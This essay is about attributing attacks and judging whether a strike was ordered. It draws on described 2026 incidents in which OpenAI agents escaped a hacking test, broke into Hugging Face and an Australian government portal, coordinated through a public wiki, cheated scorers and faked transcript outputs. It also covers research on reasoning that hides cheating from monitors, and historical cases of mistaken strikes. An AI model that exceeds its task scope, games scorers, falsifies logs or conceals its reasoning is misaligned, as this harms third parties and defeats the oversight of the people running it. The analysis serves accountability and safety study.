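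Next, suppose B is allowed to count A's fleet and finds that the twelve drones with those serial numbers are missing. This is, say, 95 per cent likely if A flew them and 1 per cent likely if C flew copies. The odds that A flew the drones, rather than C, rise by a factor of 95, to 475 to 1. Evidence does little to rule C out if C would have taken care to fake it. The count is much stronger evidence, but B can make it only in A's hangars and with A's permission.

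### The Hugging Face intrusion, day by day

The Hugging Face case shows how electronic evidence can be combined when the victim and the operator cooperate. The attack ran from 9 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face detected it, shut the intruder out and told the public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous agent system that took thousands of actions from many short-lived computing environments and had its control points on public services.

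The company had more than 17,000 recorded events to study, so it used an AI model to sort real damage from decoy activity and reconstruct the timeline, which took hours instead of days. Forlini reports that the company had first tried Anthropic's commercial models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

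Even with all this evidence, Hugging Face could not identify the attackers, which were the OpenAI models that had escaped from a hacking test. It recognised signs of a type of harness used in security research, but did not know which model was using it. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its instructions. The company thought the attacker had either defeated the safeguards on a commercial model or used an open-weight model without any, but neither explanation was correct.

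The next day, 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on internal systems. Staff connected the activity to a hacking test, but according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, nothing at that point indicated a link with Hugging Face.

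On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators examined an account at an outside service, which the report calls Organization 1, where the agents had been storing material. They found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted Hugging Face to have them revoked. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was responsible for the break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

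OpenAI's report says only that the match made it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident. The caution was justified because some of the keys the agents used were already exposed on the internet, where a different intruder could have found them. But Hugging Face also told OpenAI that it had found the network name of an internal OpenAI server, along with the same Organization 1 account. The server's name would have been weak evidence by itself, since an attacker can put a false name in a request. An unrelated attacker would have needed the same keys, the same storage account and a reason to mention OpenAI's server to produce all three matches.

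OpenAI publicly named its models on 21 July. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the delay from the weekend of 11 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI had been told.

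Hugging Face had evidence to support this admission. OpenAI had produced keys that Hugging Face knew were stolen, and Hugging Face had found the storage account independently. A company also has little to gain by falsely confessing to this kind of break-in. Ten days was quick for an attribution, but it depended on OpenAI detecting the activity, keeping the files and contacting Hugging Face.

### A German wiki and an Australian portal

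Another group of agents left traces in public. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which four outside researchers published on 4 September 2026, describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on a nearly abandoned German-language wiki, a site that visitors can edit. The agents used it to exchange answers to timed research tasks. Stan (2026) points out in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* that no monitoring system led to the discovery. After the Hugging Face attack, the researchers had searched the open web for other agents. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they asked a chatbot which kinds of website agents might have been able to write to and worked through its suggestions.

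The most obvious clue to the agents' origin was their account names. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that about half of them, such as OpenAIResearcher, referred to OpenAI. But the agents also impersonated the wiki's moderators, so a name on the site was poor evidence of who ran the account. Their IP addresses were also poor evidence, because they belonged to Tor and commercial cloud companies.

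The timing was more informative. By 21 June the agents had edited the wiki on most days for about a month. That day, the site received its first visits from addresses related to OpenAI. The agents stopped abruptly on 22 June and returned only briefly at the start of July. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had discovered the activity and intervened.

But OpenAI sells access to its models, so the researchers also had to consider whether a customer had been running the agents. Most of the evidence fit this possibility. A customer's agent might well describe itself as OpenAI's, and OpenAI could have stopped it by closing the customer's account. The tasks were harder to explain this way, because the agents were answering timed sets of questions, usually five in a row, with breaks in which they could prepare for questions they had not yet seen. This looks like an exercise for training or testing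 a model, though some customers run tests of their own. The researchers concluded that the agents appeared to be internal to OpenAI, but acknowledged that they lacked the agents' private reasoning, which only OpenAI had.

They were right, though OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the news agency Reuters had reported it. The case shows that outsiders with enough public evidence can identify an operator without its logs, but can still miss much of the activity. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported traces on at least 12 more websites. The researchers' own count reached 23 previously unreported sites, according to a news story that Euronext carried, and one researcher said they had "no idea how much is out there."

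Australia did not know there was a breach to trace until OpenAI reported it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files through the Medicare Statistics Reporting Portal, a government website for health statistics, and wrote files to an internal server. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing its models' past behaviour. The company told the Australian government on 10 September, saying that it had first been checking the facts and that the agent had been looking up answers for an internal test. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September and called the delay unacceptable.

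An Australian inquiry will examine why government systems failed to detect the breach, according to Reuters' *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026). Albanese said that three other government websites might be affected, but he could not confirm it. The evidence had been on a government server for months, but nobody knew to look for it until OpenAI admitted the breach. Investigators could then look for the files the agent had written and compare them with the company's account.

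### Tracing a state that withholds its logs

The AI-run cases differ in who held the decisive records and whether that party had run the agents.

| Case | Who first noticed | Who held the decisive records | Had they run the agents? | Time until public attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim | OpenAI and the victim | OpenAI had | 12 days from the start of the attack |
| German wiki | A moderator, who took the posts for spam | OpenAI | Yes | About 15 weeks from the first posts on the wiki |
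| Australian portal | OpenAI | OpenAI | Yes | About three months from the breach |
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic | Anthropic | No, its customers had | About two months from detection |

In the three cases from 2026, the party at fault helped establish its own responsibility. State A might refuse to do the same, and State B could not compel it. Companies face at least some legal pressure to report incidents. Nolan notes that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. The European Commission had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when.

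Even a cooperative operator may limit what outsiders can check. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, says its chief scientist and two staff members of METR, which tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face agents at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and their remit excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. According to Nolan, OpenAI had set the terms. A state that invited foreign experts to inspect its drone software could restrict them in the same way and use military secrecy as an excuse.

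GTG-1002 is more encouraging for B, because Anthropic could investigate without help from the attackers. If A ran a cyberattack on a foreign company's model, B could ask that company for its records. The attackers in the Hugging Face case also left traces with firms that had nothing to do with OpenAI, including Organization 1 and Modal. B could ask such firms, or the countries where they are based, for their logs. But a state that planned an attack carefully would run its own model and choose go-betweens in countries unlikely to help B. An act that no one ordered might be easier to trace, since a rogue agent may not have had anyone to plan its concealment. However, the agents on the German wiki used Tor without being told to hide from the site's owner.

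For the drones, B has radar tracks and the wreckage, possibly with the memory intact. South Korea read a drone's flight plan without North Korea's cooperation. A can make this harder by encrypting the memory or having the drones erase it on impact, and a modern drone that plans its own route may store nothing as useful as a return point. B would still have a good chance of tracing the drones to A's design and to a stretch of sea near A's coast. B would find it much harder to rule out that C launched them from a ship, because the best evidence against that is A's own inventory.

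Intelligence agencies sometimes obtain the records anyway. In 2018 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* and the television programme *Nieuwsuur* reported that Dutch intelligence had broken into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian state hacking group, in 2014. The Dutch could watch the group attack American targets, and they had taken over a security camera that showed who entered its offices. With access like that, B could learn whose drones they were without asking A. But B might have to show its allies the evidence to convince them, and A would then learn how B had obtained it and could cut off the access.

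## What evidence shows whether the attack was ordered?

Once B establishes that the drones belonged to A's navy, it has to find out whether anyone in A ordered the strike. Investigators may learn little about that from wreckage, as a case from Libya shows.

### Wreckage and the Kargu-2

In March 2020, forces from Libya's UN-backed government drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported that drones "hunted down" the retreating troops. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. The panel said such weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Several news outlets reported that robots might have hunted people on their own for the first time.

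The Panel held Turkey responsible for sending the Kargu-2 to Libya in breach of an arms embargo, but how the drones chose their targets was far less clear. A person can fly a Kargu-2, or it can steer itself by machine vision. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) stresses that the Panel had reported only a possible autonomous use. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn explains the difficulty in an article from The Verge, which Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* for the International Committee of the Red Cross. He says autonomy is a matter of programming, so a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually".

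In the strait, proof that a person was steering the drone would nearly settle the matter, because that person would have chosen to hit the radar station. B would then only have to ask whether the person had authority. Proof of autonomy would settle much less, because a person can still send an autonomous drone to attack. Even if the drones in Libya picked their own targets, somebody had sent them after retreating troops. B may also learn more from its radio receivers than from the wreckage, since a hand-flown drone usually needs a control signal until shortly before impact.

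For the order itself, B has six main kinds of evidence to consider.

| Evidence | Who holds it | Could a guilty A fabricate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the AI | A, or a company that ran the model for it | Easily, if A has the only copy |
| The AI's written reasoning | A, or the same company | Easily, by editing it or having a model write it |
| Reruns of the model | A, which has the model and knows the conditions | Yes, by supplying a different model or different conditions |
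| The target's value to A | B knows what it lost, and A knows what it gained | Only by attacking something less useful |
| Preparations by other forces | B and its allies, through satellites and radar | A could hide them or do without them, at some military cost |
| Intercepted communications | B's intelligence service or an ally's | Yes, if A knows where B is listening |

### Instructions from people and from other agents

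The drones' instructions include their patrol limits, their list of permitted targets and any text that an officer typed into the planning software. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the AI agents' instructions showed that OpenAI had not asked them to break into an outside company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Their instructions were to break into a particular program through one particular flaw, and included a warning that any other approach would fail.

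If A's files marked B's coast as off limits, B would similarly have some reason to doubt that A ordered the attack. But a guilty A could quickly write such a file. It could also issue a real prohibition while expecting the software to ignore it. Mythos 5 sometimes ignored prohibitions in AISI's simulations. Failing to find an order would also prove little, because the admiral could have given one aloud.

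B might also find an order that no person gave. OpenAI's agents assigned one another work on an unauthorised message board. Investigators traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. After some cases of mistaken identity, agents began signing their messages with cryptographic keys, and by 13 July at least 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages. An investigator who found a signed command to attack could easily mistake it for a human order. B would have to trace every command to its first sender and check whether that sender was a person.

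### The reasons agents gave for attacking Hugging Face

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) showed that a second model reading this text can be far better at catching misbehaviour than one that sees only actions and outputs. B could learn from the text whether the drones' software was following an order or had found its own reason to attack.

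About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues took 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and had an AI classify their reasons, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
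| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Many of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed, so the agents wanted to cheat. They believed that the scorer, the software that marks their work, would read the record of that work and disqualify cheats. But OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could have had full marks by submitting answers they had worked out within hours of setting up the board. Nobody who examined only Hugging Face's servers would have guessed the agents' motive.

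None of the listed reasons is an instruction from OpenAI's staff, and many agents wrote that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". If B found entries like these in A's logs and could be sure they were genuine, they would be very strong evidence that the attack was not ordered.

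The investigators could not be as sure of their own material. They did not have time to check the classifications closely. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for the analysis, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI selected and supplied the roughly 1,300 transcripts and attested that they were unredacted.

The agents had also developed ways to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and more than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked results. In one, the agent appeared to tell the computer to print "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents showed no sign of trying to alter their written reasoning. Still, an honest A could hand over logs that its own software had falsified. B would want to compare them with records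 that the software could not reach, such as B's own radar tracks.

### Reasons that never reach the page

Reasoning that nobody has edited can still omit the real reason for an act. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training error at Google in which a penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts also accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's safety report. Over the course of training, terms related to cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant,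 so the penalty was probably the cause.

This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. At the end, nearly two-thirds of the model's shortcuts still appeared in its written reasoning, so the reasoning remained worth reading. But B should give much more weight to an incriminating passage than to the lack of one. If A were guilty, it could also have deliberately trained its drones' software with a similar penalty. Orders might then be missing from the software's written reasoning, and A could hand over complete, unedited logs that were still misleading.

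The problem can arise without a penalty on reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on open models that used a common training setting, which discourages a model from drifting far from its original behaviour. With this setting, the model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues from an analysis of incentives that such results are to be expected. If breaking a rule earns more reward than keeping it, even after penalties for getting caught, training can favour reasoning that excuses the breach, whether or not anyone grades the reasoning. The reasons that OpenAI's agents gave may therefore be partly rationalisations, although this would not mean that the agents had been ordered to act.

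Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at this than any model current in October 2026, but that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist. A state with such a model might tell it not to mention its orders. Future logs may also contain less reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its thinking outside the usual step-by-step sequence.

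### Rerunning the model

B could also ask A to demonstrate what the drones do without any order to attack. A would load the same software, recreate the conditions of that night and see whether the drones bombed the station again. A would need to repeat the test, because such software often involves chance and may behave differently each time.

The number of reruns B needs depends on how often the software attacks without orders. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in about a fifth of AISI's runs. At that rate, 14 reruns would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. For a fault that occurs on one patrol in 10,000, B would need about 30,000 reruns for the same chance. If A blames a rare malfunction, a few hundred reruns without an attack would be no reason to accuse it of lying.

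If the drones instead attack in many of the reruns, A's account is believable, since its software can attack without an order. But the admiral might have known about this tendency and relied on it, or he might have ordered the attack even though the drones might have attacked without an order.

Recreating the conditions may be the hardest part. AISI's researchers could replay an attack because they had the agent's summary of its work and could still use the model. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the main model in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had none either. Even with access, they would have had to recreate several days of exchanges among hundreds of agents. According to Baum's analysis, agents that can recognise when they are being trained to behave safely may learn to follow the rules only during that training. The drones' software might also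 behave well in a rerun that it recognised as a test.

If A ordered the attack, it could also supply different software, perhaps a version it had trained to misbehave. B has some protection against this if the drones carried their software on board and a copy survived in the wreckage. B could then check that A's version matched the recovered copy, or run the recovered copy itself.

### What B can observe for itself

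A has less control over the evidence that B collects on its own. If A bombs a radar station, it cannot later change the fact that it benefited from the attack. To look innocent, A has to attack something of little value, and so gains little.

The value of the target is better evidence against a malfunction than against a rogue AI. A corrupted map could send the drones to any building on the coast, and most buildings there are of no military interest. But software with the goal of keeping the strait open would have the same reason as the admiral to destroy the radar. The clearest sign of a rogue AI would be a target that served the software's purpose but not its owner's. Hugging Face was such a target, because the agents broke in to look for information about the scorer and OpenAI had nothing to gain from the break-in.

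B can also look at what the rest of A's forces were doing. If A had planned to use the gap in B's radar coverage, it would probably have had ships or aircraft ready. B should concentrate on the days before the strike, because afterwards A would fear retaliation and put its forces on alert whether or not it had ordered the strike. Signs that A was unprepared, such as one of its own ferries crossing under the drones' path or its air-defence crews being on leave, are some evidence that it didn't order the strike. But an admiral who wanted only to blind one radar for one night would need few preparations, and he might leave the ferry running to avoid giving the plan away.

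Intercepted communications could be the best evidence if B recorded the order itself. Without such a recording, B could examine what A's commanders said to each other in the first few minutes after the strike, since confusion among them would suggest that the attack wasn't ordered. A could stage confusion on a line it knew B was tapping, but it would be difficult to do this convincingly across a whole headquarters, especially if B was also listening to lines that A believed were secure. Even real confusion wouldn't rule out an order, because a president and one admiral might have kept the plan from everyone else. If B hears nothing, A's leaders may have discussed the strike only in person.

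### Combining the evidence in odds

None of this evidence is conclusive, so B has to combine several weak clues. Its analysts can multiply odds to judge whether the attack was ordered, as they did when deciding between A and C.

Suppose the drones had instead destroyed a disused lighthouse. Before considering the target, B's analysts think the attack is three times as likely to have been ordered as not, which gives odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 per cent. They judge that an attack is four times as likely to hit a target without military value if nobody ordered it. This lowers the odds that it was ordered to 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent.

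A then promptly opens its records, and they support its denial. The analysts think that a state that gave no order would do this 60 per cent of the time, and one that gave an order only 20 per cent. This evidence is therefore three times as likely if the attack was unordered. The odds of an order fall to 3 to 12, or 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20 per cent.

If A can forge its records freely, a guilty A would open them just as readily as an innocent one. Opening them is then no evidence of innocence, and B's probability that A ordered the attack returns to 43 per cent. If forging is hard enough that a guilty A would produce convincing records 40 per cent of the time, the factor is 1.5 and the probability is 33 per cent. Tamper-evident records would bring it closer to 20 per cent.

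The calculation assumes that the clues are independent of each other, both if the attack was ordered and if it wasn't. A careful deceiver would break this assumption. If A had chosen the lighthouse to look innocent, it would have prepared its records for the same purpose. The more likely B thinks such a plan is, the less the records should add to what B has already inferred from the target.

Suppose instead that the target is the radar station, and that a target that useful is twice as likely if A ordered the attack. The odds rise from 3 to 1 to 6 to 1. If B trusts the records as much as in the first calculation, they lower the odds to 2 to 1, so B would still think it 67 per cent likely that A had ordered the strike. The starting odds also matter a great deal. If B's analysts had begun at even odds in the lighthouse case, the same evidence would have left them at 1 to 12, or about 8 per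 cent.

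## When states have said an attack was a mistake, who believed them?

B's analysts might base their starting odds on earlier claims that an attack was a mistake, such as those made in five cases between 1988 and 2026. No AI agent acted by itself in any of them. In three (over the Persian Gulf, in Belgrade and in Minab), American forces hit what they aimed at but had misidentified it. These three attacks were ordered, as the boarding of the Chinese ship would have been. Almost certainly, nobody ordered the launch of the Indian missile in 2022. Governments still disagree about whether Russia meant its drones to enter Poland.

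### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, near the end of the Iran–Iraq War, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iran's air force also used the airport, and the cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them. They fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

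The Pentagon first announced that the ship had shot down an F-14. Hours later Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US officer, admitted that the plane was an airliner but said it had behaved like an attacker. By his account it was outside the commercial air corridor, descending towards the ship at high speed and sending a signal associated with military aircraft.

The US Navy's inquiry, which published its findings that August, used recordings from the ship's own combat computer to establish that the airliner was in fact inside the corridor, climbing and sending a civilian signal. It blamed stress and suggested that the crew had unconsciously read the data to fit the attack they expected. Later investigations also blamed the errors of an overwhelmed crew, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). US officials had placed the *Vincennes* in international waters,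 but in 1992 Crowe conceded that it had been in Iranian waters.

Iran told the UN Security Council that the attack was deliberate. Its officials could not believe that one of the world's most advanced radar ships had confused an Airbus with a fighter about a third as long. Iran did not openly retaliate, and two weeks after the attack it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq. Some historians think it did so partly because its leaders saw the attack as a deliberate sign that the United States was about to join the war on Iraq's side. Iran was also losing on the battlefield, so it is hard to say how much the attack influenced the decision.

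President Reagan expressed regret on the first day and soon offered to pay the victims' families. Vice-President George H. W. Bush, who was running for president that summer, said he would never apologize for the United States. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The United States settled in 1996 without admitting liability and paid $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians who died. The Navy punished nobody, and in 1990 the captain received a medal for his time in command. Iranian officials have cited the medal ever since as proof of what the U.S. government really thought about the attack.

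### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than 20 people. The next day NATO said it had hit the wrong building. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred metres away.

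US officials initially blamed faulty information and an old map. In June, the diplomat Thomas Pickering gave a fuller account in Beijing. A CIA officer had known the arms agency's street address but not its exact position, so he estimated the position from the house numbers on parallel streets, a technique meant for finding one's way on the ground. Checking the lists of buildings that pilots had to avoid should have revealed the error, but the lists still showed the Chinese embassy at the address it had left in 1996. One intelligence officer had doubted the location, but his warnings did not stop the strike.

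China called the explanation unconvincing. Like Iran, it could not believe that such an advanced military had made such a basic error. Its suspicions gained some support in July, when the CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that this was the only target his agency had nominated in the campaign. In October two European newspapers, *The Observer* and *Politiken*, also cited unnamed NATO officers who said that the United States had bombed the embassy on purpose because it was relaying Yugoslav military signals. The American and British governments denied this, and nobody has published proof of it.

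Crowds attacked the US embassy in Beijing for several days and set fire to the American consul's residence in Chengdu. China suspended military contacts and human rights talks. President Clinton apologized publicly, but Chinese state television did not broadcast the apology until 11 May, after several days of protests. The United States later agreed to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, and $28 million for the building. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage to American missions. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, but China said it still did not accept the explanation.

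By then relations had largely recovered. In November 1999, six months after the bombing, the two governments had agreed on terms for China to join the World Trade Organization. China had publicly rejected the American account but was still willing to repair relations.

### An Indian missile in Pakistan

On the evening of 9 March 2022, a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile took off from India without permission from anyone in command. It flew 124 km into Pakistan, which like India has nuclear weapons, and came down near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody, though it damaged some property.

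Pakistan's military announced the next day that a high-speed object had come from India and that its radars had tracked the whole flight. India said nothing until 11 March, when it announced that a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance had caused an accidental firing, called the incident deeply regrettable and promised an inquiry.

India has never publicly explained the two-day delay. Its air force may have needed time to find out what had gone wrong, and officials may have hoped to avoid embarrassment. But India could have used the hotline between the two armies to warn Pakistan about the missile before it knew the cause. A 2005 agreement between the two countries did not apply, because it requires days of notice before ballistic missile tests, and this was an accidental launch of a cruise missile, the BrahMos.

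Pakistan dismissed India's explanation as simplistic and demanded a joint inquiry. It asked why India had not told it immediately, why the missile had not destroyed itself, and whether India's armed forces or "rogue elements" had been handling it. The last question shows that a victim may fear a loss of control more than a deliberate act, because a government that can't control its missiles is unable to promise that it won't happen again.

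Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile for a retaliatory strike but held back because something seemed wrong. A single missile without a warhead would have been a very unusual way to start a war. The US State Department said it saw no sign of anything other than an accident.

India investigated alone and in August 2022 dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. Its explanation had changed from a technical malfunction to human error. One of the officers challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court, where the air force said the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors, which carry the launch signal, plugged in. Pakistan called the outcome unsatisfactory and repeated its demand for a joint inquiry. India has announced no compensation.

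The court case is better evidence of an accident than anything India said in March. If there had been a secret order, the officer would have lost his career on false grounds and had strong reason to reveal it. Instead he argued that he had trained for maintenance work and not for operations, so he was disputing who was to blame for an accident.

### Russian drones over Poland

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, about 20 drones entered Poland over roughly seven hours. Prime Minister Donald Tusk initially counted 19 incursions. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down three or four of the drones, and several airports closed. Nobody died. Many of the drones were Gerberas, cheap Russian aircraft that often serve as decoys to draw fire from air defences.

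Russia's defence ministry said it had planned no strikes on targets in Poland and offered to talk to its Polish counterpart. It also said the drones could fly no more than 700 km, implying that they could not have reached Poland. A Russian diplomat in Warsaw said Poland had given no evidence that the drones were Russian. The claim that they had strayed came mainly from Belarus, Russia's ally, whose military chief said electronic jamming had sent them off course. Belarus had also warned Poland during the night that drones were coming, which is some evidence against a planned attack, though Belarus may have known nothing about Russia's plans.

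Poland based its case largely on the number of drones. Its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said that one or two might have malfunctioned but that 19 could not have done so by chance. Ukraine counted about 415 Russian drones that night. If one in 200 usually strays into Poland (a rate invented for illustration), about two of the 415 would do so on average. If each drone strays independently of the others, the chance of 19 or more is less than one in 100 billion.

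However, the drones may not have strayed independently. A jammer that sends out false satellite signals can mislead every drone in the area, so 19 strays might have a single cause. Poland therefore also needed evidence of where the drones went. Many had come through Belarus, and one came down more than 200 km inside Poland. The German newspaper *Die Welt* cited NATO sources who said that five had been heading for Rzeszów, the main hub for Western aid to Ukraine. A drone drifting out of control is unlikely to head for such a hub, but the public saw too little of the flight data to check whether the five were heading there.

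One piece of Poland's evidence proved unreliable. At the UN Security Council on 12 September, a Polish official showed a photograph of a damaged house in the village of Wyryki as an example of drone damage. Days later the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* reported that a missile from a Polish F-16 had probably hit the house while the jet was chasing a drone. Tusk replied that Russia was responsible for all the damage. The error did not undermine the case against Russia, but Russia could cite it in its defence.

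The allies disagreed about intent. US President Donald Trump said on 11 September that the incursion "could have been a mistake", and Tusk replied that it was not a mistake and that Poland knew it. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that Russia had launched the drones intentionally but that it was still unclear whether it had aimed them at Poland. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, saw no reason to suspect an error. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called Russia's conduct reckless whether or not it was intentional.

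Rutte's formula let NATO act without settling the argument. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the alliance's treaty, which commits members only to talk. It did not invoke Article 5, the promise of collective defence. On 12 September NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen air defences on its eastern flank. Like the no-regret responses in RAND's exercises, the operation made sense whether the cause was probing or carelessness.

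### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) reports that the local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives a UN count of 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths.

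A base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, lay less than 100 yards from the school. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites satellite images showing that the school building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

#### A changing American account

Trump at first blamed Iran, although footage showed a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran is not known to have. In early March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the United States was investigating and that "we never target civilians" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A US official later told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck (AP investigation, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

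Within two weeks of the strike, the press had reported a preliminary military finding. Crust News, citing *The New York Times*, says the military took the coordinates from an outdated Defense Intelligence Agency database that still listed the school as part of the base. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

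In June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose". He also said that it might never be known who was at fault (Pamuk and Singh, 2026, *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault*). By then he had moved from accusing Iran to nearly calling the attack a mistake, without accepting responsibility.

The investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the military delayed a standard intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. In July members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Bloomberg reported that the investigation was nearly finished and that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The findings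 were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor.

#### The UN mission's finding of recklessness

The fullest public finding came in September from a fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces were responsible and had committed the war crime of an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Shalev reports that the investigators had written to the US government three times without getting an answer.

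The mission concluded that the missiles had hit the building the Americans aimed at. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission ruled out both a stray missile and accidental damage from an attack on the base. On the question of intent, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission reasoned that the Americans had not properly verified their intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. It also reasoned that they attacked despite knowing of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

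Anzalone (2026) writes in *UN Report* that the mission found that the United States had "intentionally targeted a school building". The mission found that the Americans meant to hit that building but were reckless about whether it was civilian. This finding is compatible with Trump's statement that nobody attacked a school on purpose. But in the mission's view the strike was not an innocent accident, because the Americans ignored a danger they knew about.

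The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Legal scholar Gabor Rona takes its findings seriously but thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case (*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, 2026).

#### What is known about AI's part

The US military used AI in the campaign. O'Connor reports that the Maven Smart System, which runs on software from Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors. But this does not establish what role, if any, AI played in the Minab strike, and US Central Command, which ran the war, declined in March to comment on it.

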